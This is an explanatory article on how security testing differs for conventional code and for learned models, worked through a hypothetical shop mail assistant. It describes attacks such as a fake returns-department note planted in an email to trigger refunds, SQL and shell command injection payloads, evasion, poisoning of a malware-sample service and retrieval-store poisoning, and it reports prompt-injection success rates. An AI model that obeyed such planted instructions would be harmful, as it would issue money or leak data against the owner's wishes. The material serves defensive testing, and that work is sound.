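# Security testing of learned components compared with conventional code

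## What security testing checks in written code and in a trained model

Security testing is the search for weaknesses in a computer system so that the people who run it can deal with them before an attacker uses them. Most of its methods date from a time when programmers specified all of a system's behaviour in explicit instructions, or conventional code. Many systems now also contain learned components, usually called models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Spam filters are an old example, and language models that read documents and act on them are a newer one. Models sit inside ordinary programs, so anyone testing the whole system has to ask at each step whether a method that works on the code will also work on the model.

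### A mail assistant and its attackers

An online shop might run its customer inbox through a mail assistant with four parts. A mail parser, which is conventional code, splits each incoming message into sender, subject, text and attachments. A malware classifier, which is a learned component, scores how likely each attachment is to be malicious, and the assistant blocks files that score above a threshold. A language model reads the text and can write a reply or request a refund. A permission layer, which is a short set of rules in conventional code, allows or blocks the model's requests. One rule allows refunds only to the card used for payment, and another caps refunds at $200 per order unless an employee approves more.

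Anyone can send this system mail. A dishonest customer may want a refund for goods that arrived in perfect condition. A ransomware gang wants an employee to open an attachment, so it needs the classifier to score a malicious file as harmless. Changing an input to get a desired output from a model is called evasion. Someone seeking personal data may want the language model to include another customer's address in a reply. A more patient attacker might tamper with the classifier's training files before the shop installs it. An attacker might also steal the model itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the training investment behind model weights, the numbers that training produces, at billions of dollars, but that figure fits the largest models and is unlikely to apply to a shop's malware classifier.

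Testers write assumptions of this sort down as a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. The dishonest customer wants money, knows only what the replies reveal, controls the text of a few messages and has an evening or two to try. The gang may own a similar classifier and test thousands of files on it at leisure. A system may well resist the customer but not the gang, so a test result means little unless the tester states which attacker the test imitates.

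### How testers check conventional code

Conventional testing starts from a specification, which states what a component must and must not do, precisely enough to check against. The implementation is the code that programmers write to meet it. Goodloe's NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* defines correctness formally. Let ψ be the conditions that hold before a system S runs, and φ the requirements on the result. S is correct if, whenever ψ is true and S runs, S terminates in a state where φ is true. Anyone who can write φ down can also deduce what counts as undesired behaviour, which is what a security tester needs to know.

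A tester picks an input, executes the code and compares the output with the specified result. The oracle is whatever determines whether the output counts as a failure. *Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, illustrates this with a function that returns the day after a given date. For 28 February 1900, the correct result is 1 March, because 1900 was not a leap year. The oracle here is the calendar, whose rules are undisputed.

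A vulnerability is a gap between specification and implementation that an attacker can use. A misplaced logo in the shop's reply would depart from the specification, but it would not be a vulnerability because no attacker gains from it. Suppose instead that the shop's programmer enforces the $200 limit by checking each refund request separately, although the specification applies the limit to the whole order. A customer who requests $150 twice on one order then receives $300 without an employee's approval. A tester can prove the failure by adding the two refunds, and a programmer can find and correct the faulty line.

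The main methods for finding such gaps are these:

- Code review: people read the code, usually each change before it goes in, and look for mistakes.
- Static analysis: a tool examines the code without running it and flags patterns that tend to mean trouble.
- Fuzzing: a tool feeds the program great numbers of malformed or random inputs and watches for crashes.
- Penetration test: testers attack the system within agreed limits, to establish whether a weakness really leads to harm.
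- Red teaming: testers play a realistic adversary against a whole organisation, partly to see whether its staff notice and respond.
- Formal verification: engineers prove mathematically that the implementation meets its specification.
- Regression test: a stored test, often one that once exposed a bug, runs again after every change in case the bug has come back.

How much assurance a clean result provides depends heavily on the method. Testing can find defects but can never guarantee that there are none, as *Quality Assurance Basics* points out, because any set of tests runs only some of infinitely many possible executions. Formal verification covers every case in the specification, but it is so expensive that engineers mostly reserve it for software such as operating systems and spacecraft control.

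All seven depend on a specification, on readable source code, or on both. Fuzzing needs the least, since it can start with "must not crash" as its only specification. AI agents now do some of this bug-hunting on conventional code, and Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that defenders will probably have the advantage in the long run, especially where systems are easy to patch and verify. Much of the later argument is about whether a model can be easy to patch and verify.

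### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Nobody writes down for the malware classifier what makes a file malicious. Engineers collect a large number of files, attach a label to each ("malicious" or "harmless"), and write a training program. The model itself is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The training program sets the weights to some starting values, runs the example files through the function, measures how far the outputs fall from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then does this again, many thousands of times. The quantity it reduces is the training objective, commonly an average over the *n* examples:

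L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here w is the set of weights, f_w is the model with those weights, xᵢ is a file, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. When L stops falling or is low enough, the engineers freeze the weights and install the model.

The training program contains instructions for loading files, computing L and adjusting weights, but it need not mention encryption, hidden macros or any other sign of malware. Much the same program would produce a bird classifier if it were given photographs of birds with their names, which Goodloe describes as "the data is the algorithm". A reviewer can therefore check the program carefully and correctly, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the finished model will let a particular ransomware file through.

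Reading a model's weights reveals little about how it will score a file. A reviewer can print every weight, but the score comes from a huge number of them acting together, and there is no reason to expect any single one to stand for a rule. To learn what the model does with a new file, somebody has to run it on that file. Engineers who kept the data, the program and the random starting values could in principle repeat the training, but that would only give them a second copy of the same weights.

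The objective L is an average over the files in the collection. Engineers also want the model to generalise, meaning to give right answers on files outside the collection, and they usually check this on examples they held back from training. A low average error does not guarantee that there are no files the model gets wrong, or that such files are hard to find. This matters more for security than for ordinary accuracy, because an attacker does not pick a file at random but builds one to make the model err.

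Another difficulty is the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Goodloe asks what, other than gigabytes of example pictures, would specify a hummingbird or a cardinal. "Malicious file" is hardly easier to specify. Without a specification, a vulnerability can't be defined as a gap between specification and implementation.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, try to repair the definition by basing it on the purpose of the system instead of the model. On their account, an attacker penetrates a system by feasibly causing model-driven behaviour that violates an operational objective under a stated threat model. In their running example, an attacker plants text that a security team's assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert, all without the attacker stealing a password or breaking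 into a server. They add that a model error alone does not count as penetration. This definition is promising for the shop because an accountant can check afterwards whether refunds went only to customers who were owed them, even if nobody can define a suspicious email.

The assistant's other learned component is a language model, which is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Further training makes it better at answering questions and following instructions. To produce a reply, the software around the model has it predict a token, adds that token to the text, and repeats. The software usually picks among the likely tokens partly at random, so the same email can get different replies. The shop's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as one run of text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection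 (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing inside the model inherently separates instructions from data, which is why a stranger's email can steer it (prompt injection).

An agent is a language model together with conventional code that turns its output into actions. The code describes some tools to the model, here "reply" and "refund". When the model's output contains a refund request, the code recognises it, passes it to the permission layer, carries it out if the rules allow, and adds the outcome to the text for the next round. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) splits such applications into an outer software shell, a layer that assembles the model's prompts, and the model at the core. According to the paper, traditional software testing mainly serves the shell, while AI researchers' security analysis methods concentrate on the core.

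### Is AI testing a branch of software testing?

Specialists disagree about how much of conventional security testing still applies when behaviour is learned rather than written, and official bodies have reached different conclusions.

The clearest case for treating AI testing as a continuation of conventional software testing is Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2024. *AI Red Teaming* starts from the premise that AI systems are a type of software system, so testing them belongs within the framework of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) that software engineers have used for more than four decades. Spring and Bawa concede that the tools differ, but claim that the strategy and operations carry over. They would like AI specialists to develop new tactics and stop rebuilding the rest.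 They support their claim with three statements about all software, each addressing something that people consider unique to AI.

Spring and Bawa point out that software has always carried safety risks. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are hard to reproduce or trace to a line of code. This history is accurate, but it doesn't show that security work can also ensure safety, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that security threat modelling is in general unsuited to measuring the hazards of AI systems. That objection applies less to CISA's framework, which has room for both security and safety work, than to its terminology. Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as third-party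 evaluation of safety and security together, whereas a cybersecurity red team stages an attack to see how an organisation detects it and responds.

They also observe that all software needs testing for validity and reliability. Automated braking software must handle unexpected pedestrians, slick roads and drivers who follow too closely, and its designers test whether the real system matches their design assumptions. The parallel is good for the braking itself, because an engineer can write down a stopping distance. But if the car uses a trained model to recognise pedestrians, Goodloe finds no specification for that part except the data, and it is unclear which design assumptions a tester would check it against.

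The boldest of the three statements is that software systems are "fundamentally probabilistic". Spring and Bawa support it with Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which they take to mean that one cannot in general prove non-trivial properties of programs ahead of time. They also cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where an attacker could take control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of network input.

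Neither Rice's theorem nor the NGINX flaw is really about probability. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given non-trivial property, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as they do in formal verification. A memory flaw like the one in NGINX is a definite mistake in the code, not a matter of chance. Race conditions, which they also mention, are a better example of ordinary software that behaves differently from run to run. The examples do show that conventional code can be unpredictable and that a tiny change of input can alter what it does, so these traits are not new with AI. Still, the NGINX flaw was at a specific place in the source code, where developers could fix it.

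ISO (2025) takes a similar approach to CISA's in a technical specification that applies its existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems, adding AI-specific detail where needed.

The opposing view is that learned components differ in kind from conventional code, and that testers should organise their work around the difference. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, partly supports this view. Its appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software lists underdeveloped testing standards, greater opacity, and difficulty in "determining what to test", and warns that earlier guidance does not comprehensively address evasion and other attacks on machine learning. Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who ran an early prompt injection competition, made the point more bluntly in Lenny's Podcast's *Sander Schulhoff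 2.0*: "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." But the programme notes for that conversation, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, list merging classical cybersecurity expertise with AI knowledge as part of the solution, so this is not a call to keep the two separate.

Others think the job is broader. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, the panelist Gavin Klondike describes AI red teaming as "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it covers ethics and safety as well as security. Part of the disagreement is about what the term "red teaming" should cover, which experiments can't settle.

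The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says a separate code is justified because AI has "distinct differences to software", including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and indirect prompt injection. But it also tells readers to treat the document as an addendum to the code of practice for software.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how AI vendors handle reports of flaws. It describes two views of AI vulnerabilities. One is that they may be special because they exploit rules that a system inferred from data. The other is that the mechanism may not matter, since a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability however it works. Of the 264 vendors studied, about 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among policies that specified whether a given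 issue was in scope, 90% included theft of a model by repeated querying and 71% included prompt injection, but only 27% included jailbreaking (talking a model out of its content rules) and 17% included hallucination. Vendors seem most willing to accept reports that resemble breaches they already know how to classify. This gives some support to the view that outcomes matter more than mechanisms, though it may only show that vendors already had categories for those breaches.

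*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) takes a position between the two camps, treating AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Its evidence comes from an earlier review, which several of the same researchers helped to write, comparing 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported the preparatory stage in which testers and client agree on scope and rules, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of conventional software. The cyber papers covered those stages better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

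Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because commercial testers publish little of their work and CISA said in 2024 that partners had begun to ask it for penetration tests of language models. If the pattern holds in practice, the mail assistant would be poorly tested. One team would test the language model but not the parser, the other would test the parser but not the model, and both could miss a refund limit that checks requests when it should check orders.

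Sinha and colleagues accept that AI differs from ordinary software in three ways. It works in domains such as vision and language where ordinary software struggles, it fails in ways that people do not foresee, and its inner workings are opaque. They also accept that some of its flaws have no known fix. But they reject the separate institutions that some proponents of the opposing view want, such as dedicated centres for coordinating disclosure and separate bounty programmes for AI flaws. They argue that attackers take the easiest path, whether it runs through software or a model. Secure components can combine into an insecure system, and the right controls can make a system secure even if some of its components are not. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) take a similar position in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, with one level of red teaming for the whole system and another for the model.

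This is a strong argument for giving one team responsibility for the parser, the classifier, the language model and the permission layer, under one threat model. Sinha and colleagues also claim, with less support, that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do. Even if attackers ignore the distinction, it does not follow that the same testing tools work on both kinds of system. A team can agree on its scope, rules and adversary, as cyber red teams always have, and still learn a good deal about the parser but very little about the classifier from a week of fuzzing or a clean code review.

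## Sorting the system's weaknesses by where they come from

A team that tests the whole mail assistant under one threat model will find different kinds of failures, such as a crash in the parser, a malicious file that the classifier let through, and a refund the shop did not owe. The people who can fix the parser may be unable to change a language model that the shop rents from a supplier. So the team has to work out where each failure comes from before choosing tools or assigning repairs.

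### Finding the cause

The first step is to list the system's parts and what could go wrong in each. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) drew up an early list of this kind for learned components in general, in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. They split a generic system into nine parts, from raw data in the world through dataset assembly and the learning algorithm to the model's inputs and outputs, and identified 78 risks. For the shop's classifier, this method adds items that a diagram of the running assistant would leave out, such as the service that supplied the malware samples and the antivirus program that labelled them.

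Testers can rarely identify the cause from the damage alone. Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, set learning-specific threats beside conventional ones that do the same harm. A thief can imitate the classifier by sending it many files and training a new model on its outputs, or break into the server and copy the weights. A model may become very slow because of a sponge attack (an input built to use as much computation as possible) or an ordinary flaw in the software that runs it.

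In a mixed system the cause can lie in four places:

- Code: the programmers' instructions depart from the specification or leave out a check.
- Weights: the model misjudges some inputs although its training data were honest, or someone has edited the weights directly.
- Training data: particular records, planted or merely careless, taught the model the bad behaviour.
- The join between model and code: each works roughly as its makers intended, and the harm comes from how the code assembles the model's input or acts on its output.

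Three questions, taken in order, usually separate them.

1. Suppose an employee had typed the model's output by hand. Should the code have refused it? If so, the cause is in the code, whatever led the model to produce that output.
2. If the code was right to accept it, did the model receive text from someone with no authority to instruct it, and did the model follow that text? If so, the cause is in the join.
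3. If the model simply misjudged its input, can anyone point to training records that taught it the error? If so, the cause is in the training data, and otherwise it is in the weights.

The third question is the hardest to answer, because a conclusive test would require retraining the model without the suspect records. The distinction between bad records and a general tendency to err is also a little artificial, since all the weights come from data. It is still useful, because a team can delete only the records.

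Where a weakness comes from largely determines how to test for it. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) organise a testing framework from the Chinese company Tencent around this idea, dividing an agent's weaknesses into four layers. They check the underlying servers for known flaws with more than 1,400 fixed matching rules, and have a language model audit the data flow in the tools' source code. They test the agent's behaviour through adversarial conversation, and the model's resistance to forbidden requests through large numbers of attacks that another model judges. As they point out, nobody can write a text-matching rule that decides whether an attacker has talked a model out of its restrictions, and using a language model to look up known server flaws would lose the speed and repeatability of a rule.

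The layers describe where a weakness appears, which is not always where it starts. For example, when an agent leaks an address in conversation, the cause may be a badly written database query.

### Conventional and learned classes of weakness

Conventional security has long-established names for common weaknesses. A memory error lets an input read or write outside the space the program set aside for it. Injection occurs when a program builds a command from untrusted text and some of that text runs as part of the command. Broken access control means the code fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they request. Unsafe deserialisation is a danger when a program rebuilds objects from a saved file, because a hostile file can make the program run an attacker's instructions as it loads. Model files can also carry this flaw, so checking them for it is part of ordinary code testing. In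 each case, a programmer omitted a check or got it wrong at an identifiable place in the code.

For learned components, the most widely used counterpart is the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute as NIST AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants to break, controls and knows. Three of the properties an attacker may break are familiar from conventional security. Integrity fails when the system stops doing its job correctly and serves the attacker's aim. Availability fails when legitimate users can't get timely service. Privacy covers leaks of training data and of the model itself, which a conventional tester would call confidentiality. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth category, misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on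 the output.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the underlying platform out of their taxonomy because conventional taxonomies cover them. A tester who used only their taxonomy would therefore not examine the mail parser.

Evasion requires control of an input while the model is in use, but not access to the weights. Recent methods that use only the model's answers typically succeed on test classifiers in fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers have evaded the malware model of the security company Cylance, and they evaded Proofpoint's mail protection by training and studying an imitation of it. Real attackers may not need such effort. One investigation found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and these used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

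Poisoning requires control over some of the training data, or over the weights or training code. It can break availability, as when an attacker fills spam with words common in legitimate mail so that the retrained filter blocks legitimate mail too. It can also break integrity for a few chosen inputs. Attackers do not always need to control the labels. Some malware-sharing services accept files from anyone, and antivirus signatures then supply the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident in which somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, causing the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. A backdoor is harder to carry out because the attacker must usually plant the trigger during training and later put it into an input.

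In privacy attacks, the attacker usually needs only to send queries. These attacks may reveal whether a given record was in the training set, recover parts of the records, or reproduce the model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user typing to the model, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker controls a resource that the model will read, such as a web page. A customer's email to the shop does not fit clearly into either category, since the customer is both a correspondent and an outsider. Misuse also requires little more than query access. A stranger who coaxes the assistant into drafting a scam letter has misused it even if the shop issues no refund and leaks no data.

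| Class | What the attacker must control | What fails | Usual place of the cause | Who can remove the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | An input to the program | Integrity, availability or confidentiality | Code | The program's maintainers |
| Injection (SQL or shell) | Text that the program puts into a command | Integrity or confidentiality | Code | The program's maintainers |
| Broken access control | A request, often from an ordinary account | Integrity or confidentiality | Code | The program's maintainers |
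| Unsafe deserialisation | A file or message that the program loads | Integrity, often of the whole machine | Code | The program's maintainers |
| Evasion | An input to the finished model | Integrity | Weights | Nobody completely; the model's trainers can make it harder |
| Poisoning | Training data, weights or training code | Integrity or availability, sometimes privacy | Training data or weights | Whoever controls the data and can retrain |
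| Privacy attack | Queries to the model | Privacy of the data or the model | Training data and weights | The model's trainers, usually at some cost in accuracy |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | Integrity, availability or privacy | Join | Nobody completely; the trainers and the shop can each reduce the risk |
| Misuse | Queries to the model | The owner's limits on output | Weights | Nobody completely; the trainers can make it harder |

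The properties that fail are much the same in both halves of the table, but the last column differs. A maintainer who finds a missing check can add it, whereas Kawamoto and colleagues know of no learning algorithm whose models behave correctly on every adversarial input. People expect a conventional repair most often for prompt injection, because it so closely resembles a conventional flaw.

### SQL injection and prompt injection side by side

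SQL is the language in which programs put questions to databases. Suppose the mail parser takes an order number from the subject line and looks up the order by gluing text together:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
```

For an honest customer with order A1042, the database receives a query ending in `number = 'A1042'` and returns one row. A dishonest customer writes `x' OR '1'='1` in the subject line. The database now receives:

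```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The customer's first quotation mark closes the string early, so the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer's order.

The programmer can remove the cause with a parameterised query, which sends the query and the value separately:

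```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?"
database.run(query, [number])
```

The database works out the structure of the query from the first line alone. It then puts the customer's text in place of the question mark, as a value to compare with stored order numbers. No order has the number `x' OR '1'='1`, so the database returns nothing. The programmer doesn't have to foresee particular attacks, because no value can change the query's structure once the database has fixed it.

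The software around the language model also glues text together:

```
prompt = shop_instructions + "Customer's message: " + message
```

This time the dishonest customer adds a line to the message, made to look like a note from the returns department, stating that staff have inspected the goods and the assistant should refund the order in full. The natural repair would be to send the instructions first, let the model fix their structure, and bring in the message afterwards as a mere value. The model offers no such step. If the shop's instructions are the tokens s₁ to sₖ and the message is m₁ to mₙ, the model computes

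P(next token | s₁, …, sₖ, m₁, …, mₙ)

and all the tokens pass through the same weights. Nothing in the calculation limits the message to the role of a value. Nor should the message have no influence at all, because the assistant could not answer mail if its contents made no difference.

Developers can put markers around the message to label it as outside text, and modern models come with special markers for this purpose. But the model has to learn from training what the markers mean, and it can mistake text for a user's request because of how the text sounds. An SQL parser has no comparable weakness for values that sound like queries. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested for this confusion in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages in different markers, trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal state which marker surrounded a passage,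 and then tried the classifiers on text whose style did not match its marker. Text that sounded like a user's request mostly registered as one, even inside a marker for material from a tool. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Vassilev and colleagues call the missing separation of data from instructions "similar" to the flaw behind SQL injection, while David C, in the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous. They disagree less than this suggests, because the symptom is similar and David C is worried about the remedy. In both prompt injection and SQL injection, outside data acts as an instruction. But a developer who thinks of prompt injection as another kind of SQL injection will look for the equivalent of the parameterised query, and may believe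 a vendor who offers one.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C would rather class prompt injection with an older problem, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Suppose the shop has a program that can open every invoice on file and email it. If the program sends customers any invoice they name, it is a confused deputy. A programmer can fix it by making it check that the invoice belongs to the customer who asked.

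The language model is the same sort of deputy, because it can request refunds and no customer can. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" because it can't reliably track whose wishes it is acting on, and concludes that designers can make an attack less likely and less harmful but can't rule it out. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. This description shifts attention from the wording of the attack to the model's powers, which the shop can limit.

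An obvious objection is that developers now train models to rank instructions by their source, and that such models do resist many attacks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI does this. The sources come in a fixed order: the model's provider, the application's developer, the user, and last the output of tools. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that would satisfy source i. Going down the order,

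Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should therefore follow a lower-level instruction only when it is compatible with every instruction above it. If the shop forbids replies containing other customers' addresses and a message asks for such an address, the model should ignore the request because no reply can satisfy both.

This is a clear specification, which most of a language model's behaviour lacks, but it is difficult to get the model to follow it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to do so by having an attacking model write conflicting messages and revise them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. A short program graded each reply, and training adjusted the weights towards replies that passed. On an internal set of fixed prompt injections, resistance rose from 44% to 100%.

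They then paid 127 people to attack the model, usually offering a $510 bounty per target, and let them refine their attempts. These testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked the replies, the figure fell to 7.1%. The testers worked on different tasks from the fixed set, such as extracting a secret PIN, so their persistence may not fully explain why the trained model resisted every fixed attack but failed on 11.7% of their tasks. Even so, the perfect score on fixed attacks did not mean that the training had removed the cause of the weakness.

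Results on stronger models support both sides. Willison (2026) reports a test very close to the shop's situation, in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and nobody got it to reveal its secret. According to VentureBeat, however, when the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

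Newer models have continued to improve, though unevenly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, to which its earlier models had been highly vulnerable. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against one version of the model in August 2026. For instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool output, the average success rates across three versions ranged from 2.94% to 3.77%. The shop's problem is closer to these hidden instructions. If its assistant failed 3% of the time, a customer who sent a hundred such messages could expect about three to succeed, and email costs almost nothing to send.

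The assistant in Willison's report also had an easier rule to follow. Its instructions were never to reveal credentials or run commands based on an email, so it could refuse every such request. But the shop's assistant must grant some refunds based on what customers write. A customer who falsely claims that a vase arrived broken is not injecting instructions, and no ranking of sources will expose the lie, because the shop's instructions are to refund broken goods.

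The objection refutes the claim that training is useless, but it does not overturn David C's main point. A parameterised query removes the cause of SQL injection for every possible value, while training only lowers the success rate of prompt injection, which still depends on the attacker, the task and the number of tries. A tester should therefore record prompt injection as a risk with a measured success rate, never as a bug that has been fixed.

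### Eight failures of the mail assistant

The table applies the three questions to eight plausible failures.

| Failure | Cause | First test | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overlong header overwrites the parser's memory | Code | Fuzz the parser | The parser's maintainers |
| Two $150 refunds on one order slip under the $200 cap | Code | Review the rule, then test order totals | The shop's programmer |
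| A gang alters a ransomware file until the classifier scores it harmless | Weights | Search for altered files that still work | The classifier's trainers, in part |
| The classifier passes one ransomware family after somebody flooded a sample-sharing service with lookalikes | Training data | Trace and inspect the samples of that family | Whoever collects the data and retrains |
| A fake staff note in an email leads the model to request a refund | Join | Send test emails with planted notes | The shop and the model's supplier |
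| A reply repeats an address from old customer mail used in training | Training data | Try to draw out records known to be in the training set | Whoever chose the data and retrains |
| A false returns policy turns up in the document store | Code and join | Check who can write to the store, then plant a document | The shop |
| A file name written by the model runs as a shell command | Code | Feed hostile names straight to the code | The shop's programmer |

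The two ransomware failures look identical to the employee who opens the attachment. A tester can tell them apart by checking whether the classifier misses the whole family or only files that someone has carefully altered. Similarly, if the leaked address was in the text that the software gave the model for that reply, training did not cause the leak, and the tester should look for a faulty database query or a missing access check.

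Weaknesses in the document store are harder to classify. Many assistants search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a message and add them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an attacker gets a page into the shop's collection stating that customers may keep the goods after a refund. The model's weights don't change, because the model isn't trained on the page. People often call this attack poisoning, which suggests a fault in the training data, but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads. They cite work in which a single crafted document was enough for such an attack.

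This classification matters in practice because deleting the page ends the attack at once, whereas deleting a poisoned training file leaves the finished model unchanged. The tester therefore first asks how an outsider got write access to the store, as in a conventional security test. If a permission check was missing, the code is at fault. The join is also at fault, since the software presented whatever it retrieved as if it were shop policy. Training the model to ignore instructions from low-ranking sources would help little here, because the page doesn't need to contain an instruction, only a false statement in a place the model is supposed to rely on.

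The last failure in the table comes mostly from the conventional code, although it looks like prompt injection. Suppose the model suggests a file name for each attachment, and the code saves the file by pasting that name into a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. In many shells, a semicolon separates commands. An attacker writes an email that leads the model to suggest a name containing a semicolon and a second command, and the shell runs both commands.

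By the first question, the main fault is in the conventional code. If an employee had typed the same name, the code should have refused it or handled it as plain text, so this is ordinary command injection. Yang and colleagues likewise observe that the servers that give agents their tools are ordinary code with ordinary flaws, which attackers can now reach by a new route. The repair works like a parameterised query. The programmer calls the file-saving program directly and passes the name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it. A tester can check the repair without running the model, by giving the function a list of hostile names.

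Retraining the model would have been the wrong response because it would have made hostile file names rarer without removing the vulnerability. The next such name could still have triggered it, as could a name with a stray semicolon that the model produced by accident. Even after the repair, an email may still cause the model to produce a misleading file name. That is a separate finding that originates in the join, and the shop has to decide how much harm a badly named file can do.

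## Writing security requirements for a model that has no full specification

Only some of these eight failures have an oracle. A fuzzer can detect the overwritten memory on its own because the parser crashes, and a tester can detect the broken refund cap by adding up the refunds. But when the classifier lets an altered ransomware file through, there is no document to show what score the file should have received. Before testing can start, somebody has to decide what the shop can reasonably require of the classifier and write it in a form that a tester can check.

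### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observations to true (acceptable) or false. The function is partial because it may give no answer for some tests. The paper compares oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. A real oracle can differ from the ground truth by passing wrong behaviour or failing acceptable behaviour.

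Nobody has a rule that could serve as the oracle for whether an attachment is malicious. If one existed, the supplier could have programmed it instead of training a classifier. For example, ransomware and backup software both encrypt a user's files. The main difference is whether the owner agreed to it, and the file's bytes don't record that.

An analyst can still reach a verdict on most attachments by running them on an isolated machine and watching what they do. But each attachment may take an hour, and the verdict covers only that file. Barr and colleagues call this effort the human oracle cost, and it rules out checking a million altered files by hand.

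Conventional code often lacks a full specification too. According to Barr and colleagues, practitioners write test plans but "do not often write specifications at all". Testers rely instead on implicit oracles, such as the crash checks used in fuzzing. A crash check rarely rejects acceptable behaviour, but it misses any wrong output that doesn't cause a crash.

Somebody could usually write the missing specification for conventional code. The programmer who checked each refund separately would have agreed, if asked, that the $200 limit applied to the whole order. But nobody can fully define a malicious file, so the shop can only write a partial specification, a set of statements that every acceptable model must satisfy but that some unacceptable models will satisfy too.

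*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) describes how engineers can derive such statements from the requirements for the whole system. The requirements for a classifier of British road signs, for instance, come from those for a self-driving car meant for use in the UK. Engineers then turn the model's requirements into performance criteria for tests and, where possible, formal properties to prove, a step the paper calls requirement encoding. The shop would start with its money, its customers' data and its employees' computers, and work out what each part of the assistant must do to protect them.

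### Changes that should not alter the verdict

A common partial requirement for classifiers is stability: a small change to the input should not change the output. If f is the classifier, x an input, d a measure of distance and ε the largest change considered small, the requirement is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

A tester can look for violations without knowing the right label for x, and for some models engineers can even prove that none exist around a given x. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, identify two limitations. Nobody can list every x around which the classifier ought to be stable, because nobody can foresee all future inputs. The size and shape of the neighbourhood are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small neighbourhoods because people agree that everything inside them belongs to the same class,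 but the full region that shares x's class is probably larger and less regular.

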